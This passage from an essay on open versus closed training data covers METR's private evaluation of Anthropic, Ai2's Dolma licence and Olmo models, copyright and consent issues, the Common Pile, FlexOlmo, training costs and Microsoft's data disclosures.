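### Private access for an evaluator

A developer can also show its evidence to a chosen outsider. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and METR took no payment.

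Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

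This arrangement did produce public criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR was not auditing training data, and much of what it saw would not appear in even the most open release. Training data doesn't include how many people a company employs or how its staff use AI, so private access is better than open data for questions like these. But readers can't repeat the analysis, and the company chooses who gets access and what they may publish.

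A check of the training data could combine the two approaches. Choi and colleagues assume a trusted checker who receives the data and checkpoints and keeps them secret. A regulator could require a closed developer to submit to such a check, so someone outside the company would know what the model was trained on. Everyone else would have to trust the checker, and independent researchers would still have no corpus to study.

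## What does releasing the data cost, and who can bear it?

Lo accepts that openness slows a lab down. When Lambert asked him on Interconnects whether a lab that kept its data private could make faster progress, Lo said yes and called the work involved "such a time sink". He explained that good data is hard to find in any case, and that Ai2 also had to study each source closely enough to share it with everyone.

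Soldaini said companies constantly offered to sell data to Ai2 but refused to let the team publish it, a problem that more work can't solve. A closed lab can sign these deals, even in the middle of a training run. Lo gave the example of a developer that acquires new data three trillion tokens into pretraining and has to decide where to use it. He also said developers label their data by type so that, if adding more of one type keeps improving the model, they know what to negotiate for next. Ai2 could also find out which type helps, but it would usually have to find a source it could republish or generate the text itself.

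Publishing also creates work after the release. Lambert said that everything Ai2 uploads brings requests for support, and that Ai2 didn't want a whole department to deal with them. Nobody in the interview estimated how much faster Ai2 would have been if it had kept its work closed.

### Copyright, consent and personal information

A developer that publishes its training corpus takes a greater legal risk than one that keeps the same corpus secret. Both have copied the web pages they trained on, but the first also distributes them and gives their authors an easy way to find out about the copying. If the corpus is secret, an author would need a lawsuit, or an unreliable test on the finished model, to discover it.

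American courts have not settled when such training is lawful. The Rio Times reviewed the cases in November 2026 in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. In June 2025, two judges in California ruled for AI companies under fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. One of the judges, however, said such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

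These disputes are about training. Even if the courts decide that training on a book is fair use, a developer may still have no right to put the book online for anyone to download. Closed developers could therefore win all their cases without making Ai2's position much safer.

Consent is a separate problem, because people who write for the web have rarely agreed to let their work be used to train language models. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) note that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply from mid-2023. They also cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the pretraining data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

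Personal information is harder to deal with after publication. Ai2 masked email addresses and phone numbers in Dolma, but it admits that the tools for this are imperfect. If someone later asks Ai2 to remove a page about them, it can delete its own copy but not the copies other people have downloaded. The deletion would also interfere with Lo's replay experiments, because it would change the corpus and researchers could no longer repeat the original training exactly.

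### Dolma's new licence

Ai2 released Dolma in August 2023 under its own restrictive ImpACT licence. It later switched to ODC-BY, which lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the dataset if they credit the source.

*Making a switch* explains why Ai2 changed Dolma's licence. Ai2 had released Dolma as the corpus for Olmo, but researchers were also using it to guess what closed models had trained on, to train multilingual models and to test cheaper training methods. They told Ai2 that this work needed a more flexible licence. People who had already downloaded Dolma could use their copies under the new terms, and anyone who had built a dataset from it could choose their own licence.

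The change removed only Ai2's own restrictions. As Kandpal and colleagues point out, ODC-BY covers a collection and not the individual documents in it, so the people who wrote those documents keep their copyright. Ai2's permission to use Dolma therefore doesn't give a researcher permission from those writers.

### Using only openly licensed text

One response is to leave out everything whose owner hasn't allowed reuse. The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte corpus of text that is either in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. Soldaini is one of its authors, but Lo is not.

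The text comes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, code and British parliamentary records. The team also transcribed more than 1.1 million YouTube videos, about 470,000 hours, from channels it had checked by hand.

The team had to check licences carefully because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant. It dropped sources where it couldn't be confident that the licence came from the owner. For web pages, it searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices. A notice may apply only to a photograph on the page, so the team reviewed the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those where everything was under an open licence. It also excluded text generated by language models, since it is unclear who can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

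Kandpal and colleagues tested the corpus by training two models with 7 billion weights, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They performed about as well as the 7-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which had similar training budgets but used unlicensed text. This is good evidence that a developer can make a useful model without unlicensed text. But the Llama models date from 2023, and developers now train on far more text. Ai2 used 5.27 trillion tokens for the largest Olmicro model, which has fewer than half as many weights as Comma. The comparison can't show whether openly licensed text would be enough at that scale.

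An open licence also doesn't settle whether the writer consented to this use. Someone who chose a Creative Commons licence in 2010 agreed to reuse in general terms, but probably wasn't thinking of language models. Many of these licences require credit, which is easy to give when sharing the text, but nobody can yet reliably credit the documents behind a model's answer.

### Contributing data without publishing it

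FlexOlmo, a 2025 system that Lo co-authored, is meant for data owners who might let a model learn from their text but not let strangers read it. It is a mixture of experts, a model with several interchangeable blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token.

The organisers first train a model on public data and give each data owner a copy. The owner adds a new expert and trains it on the private data, while the public part of the model stays fixed. The owner then sends back the new expert's weights and keeps the data. Because every owner trains alongside the same fixed model, the organisers can combine the experts without pooling the data for more training. Each expert comes with a set of numbers that the router uses to match it with suitable text. If an owner withdraws, the organisers can remove their expert and keep using the others.

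Outsiders can't search the private data for leaked test questions, count how often a passage appears in it, or repeat the expert's training. A model with such an expert is not fully open by Lo's list. Researchers can still run the model with and without the expert to measure what one owner's data contributed. This is a rough substitute for retraining, but it doesn't show which documents mattered. Withholding the data also doesn't guarantee that it stays secret, because an expert may memorize passages and reproduce them.

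### How far behind are fully open models?

When Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it described the Think model with 32 billion weights as "narrowing the gap" with the best open-weight models of similar size, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, so by Ai2's own account Olmo was still behind. The model scored 89.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 96.1% on the MATH benchmark, though a MATH score that close to the maximum is little help in comparing it with other strong models. Ai2 called the base models, which have had no post-training, competitive with Gemma 3 and with Qwen 2.5, which was already a generation old.

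Three weeks later Ai2 reported that longer reinforcement learning had raised the Think model's scores by more than 20 points on IFBench (another test of following instructions), more than five on the AIME mathematics competition and more than four on ZebraLogic. The extra training made further passes over Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, and outsiders later found about half of ZebraLogic's test questions in that data. Part of the ZebraLogic gain may have come from memorization, unless Ai2 had already removed the questions.

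In his launch post, Lambert called Olmo 3 32B "the best open-source language model ever released". When he left Ai2, he wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the Olmo models had obviously been far from the frontier, even among models of their size. The two judgments are probably compatible. Few developers release everything, so a model can lead that group and still be well behind the best open-weight models.

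Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3, and a developer with more money can train for longer whether or not it publishes anything, so the whole gap can't be attributed to publishing data. Lo and Soldaini's account makes it likely that openness reduces performance somewhat, but nobody has trained the same model with and without the data that Ai2 had to turn down.

Among very small models, fully open ones are doing well. Ai2 reports that the largest Olmicro model, which has 2.7 billion weights, averaged 56.5 on Ai2's own benchmarks. The slightly larger SmolLM3 scored 56.7 after training on more than twice as many tokens. Ai2 also compared Olmicro with models that used a similar amount of computation, and only Falcon-H1 scored higher. But that comparison left out models trained to imitate a larger model, which is a common way to improve a small one.

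### The cost of training

Computing is a large expense for any developer, open or closed. The table gives rough processor time for some of Ai2's work, calculated from Ai2's figures and an estimate Groeneveld made on Interconnects. The processors came from different generations, so the numbers show only the scale.

| Training | Set-up | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 275M, pretraining | 8 processors for about a day | About 190 |
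| Olmicro 2.7B, pretraining | 128 processors for about a week | About 21,500 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, extra reinforcement learning only | 224 processors for 21 days | About 113,000 |
| A 7B Olmo model, pretraining | 5 trillion tokens at 7,000 a second per processor | About 200,000 |

Many university groups could repeat the first of these runs, and some could manage the second. For larger models, Groeneveld hoped that universities and Ai2 would divide the work. A university with 200 good processors could test an idea on models of up to about 3 billion weights, and Ai2 could then try it at 30 billion. Someone would have to keep paying for the larger runs.

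### The move to Microsoft

In March 2026 Ai2 announced that Farhadi was leaving as chief executive. Bill Hilf, its board chair, told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary", and that such work was very hard inside a nonprofit. The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with companies that spend billions was the best use of charitable money.

Ai2's funding was changing too. It now depends mainly on the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under instructions left by Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who started Ai2. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing Ai2's annual budget with funding for individual proposals, and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open models. They also said that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded. A foundation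 spokesperson said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same".

Farhadi and at least nine others from Ai2 joined Microsoft, including Lo, Soldaini, Groeneveld and Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led Olmo. Microsoft told GeekWire that they were working on post-training and on the core mission of its Superintelligence team. By August Farhadi was leading that team, and he told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that its long-term mission was self-sufficiency in AI.

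Lo doesn't appear to have publicly explained the move or discussed openness since. His last known statement on the subject is the abstract for his Texas talk in February 2026, shortly before the departures began. His new job doesn't show that he has changed his mind, since he may still think research requires open data while working for a company that doesn't release its own.

### What Microsoft discloses

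Microsoft released its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) describes the training data as "clean, traceable", and argues that a developer can't understand a model's behaviour without being able to account for what shaped the model. This resembles Lo's argument for open data, though nothing connects the statement to him. But Lo wants outsiders to be able to trace the data, while Microsoft promises only that its data is traceable.

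Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives outsiders a short description of the model's training data in the format that EU law requires. It names three public sources: GitHub, Wikipedia and Common Crawl. Microsoft also used pages collected by Bing's crawler and private datasets whose suppliers it keeps confidential. In the field for the most relevant website domains, the company lists types of site, such as news outlets and online shops, without naming any domains. It confirms that the data includes copyrighted material, and responds to the question about personal data by saying that it follows the law.

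According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, Microsoft pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens, mainly of licensed material. Microsoft's summary doesn't give the shares of licensed, public and crawled text, so readers can't check even the basic claim that most of the data was licensed.

Some of the data could never go into a fully open release. Microsoft used conversations with its Copilot assistant in post-training, except those from users who had opted out or belonged to certain excluded groups. It removed identifying details first, but few people would expect their chats to be released publicly. An open developer has to do without this kind of data or ask people to donate it.

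### Fully open development after the departures

Ai2 still pretrains models from scratch and publishes the data. It released Olmicro on November 30, 2026, as the first of four open releases planned for that week, and said its commitment to accessible research was unchanged. But the largest Olmicro model is less than a tenth the size of the largest Olmo 3. Ai2 says researchers wanted models they could study on modest hardware. Smaller models also suit an institute with less money for large runs, though Ai2 doesn't give that as a reason.

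Ai2 still does some work on large models. In October it released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models. Groeneveld had said in early 2025 that Ai2 looked into a bigger model of this type and found the engineering somewhat difficult. The team decided that it could do the work, but that anyone who wanted to train the model further would need their own engineers. The new software may reduce that burden, but someone still has to pay for the computing. Ai2 also doesn't release everything it makes equally openly. It described AstaBrief, a model for writing scientific reports that it released the same month, as "open-weights".

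Public money now covers part of the cost. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are funding a five-year, $152 million project, led by Ai2, to build open models for science. Its first computing systems came online in May, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). The funding averages about $30 million a year, which is a lot for academic research but very little next to the billions that Hilf said companies were spending.

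Nvidia can afford much more, and it has a commercial reason to be generous, since people who build on free models need processors. Its Nemotron releases include many training datasets, though perhaps not the full corpus. Nvidia can give away the data it has the right to share. With the rest, it faces the same copyright problem as Ai2, and a lawsuit against it could be worth far more.
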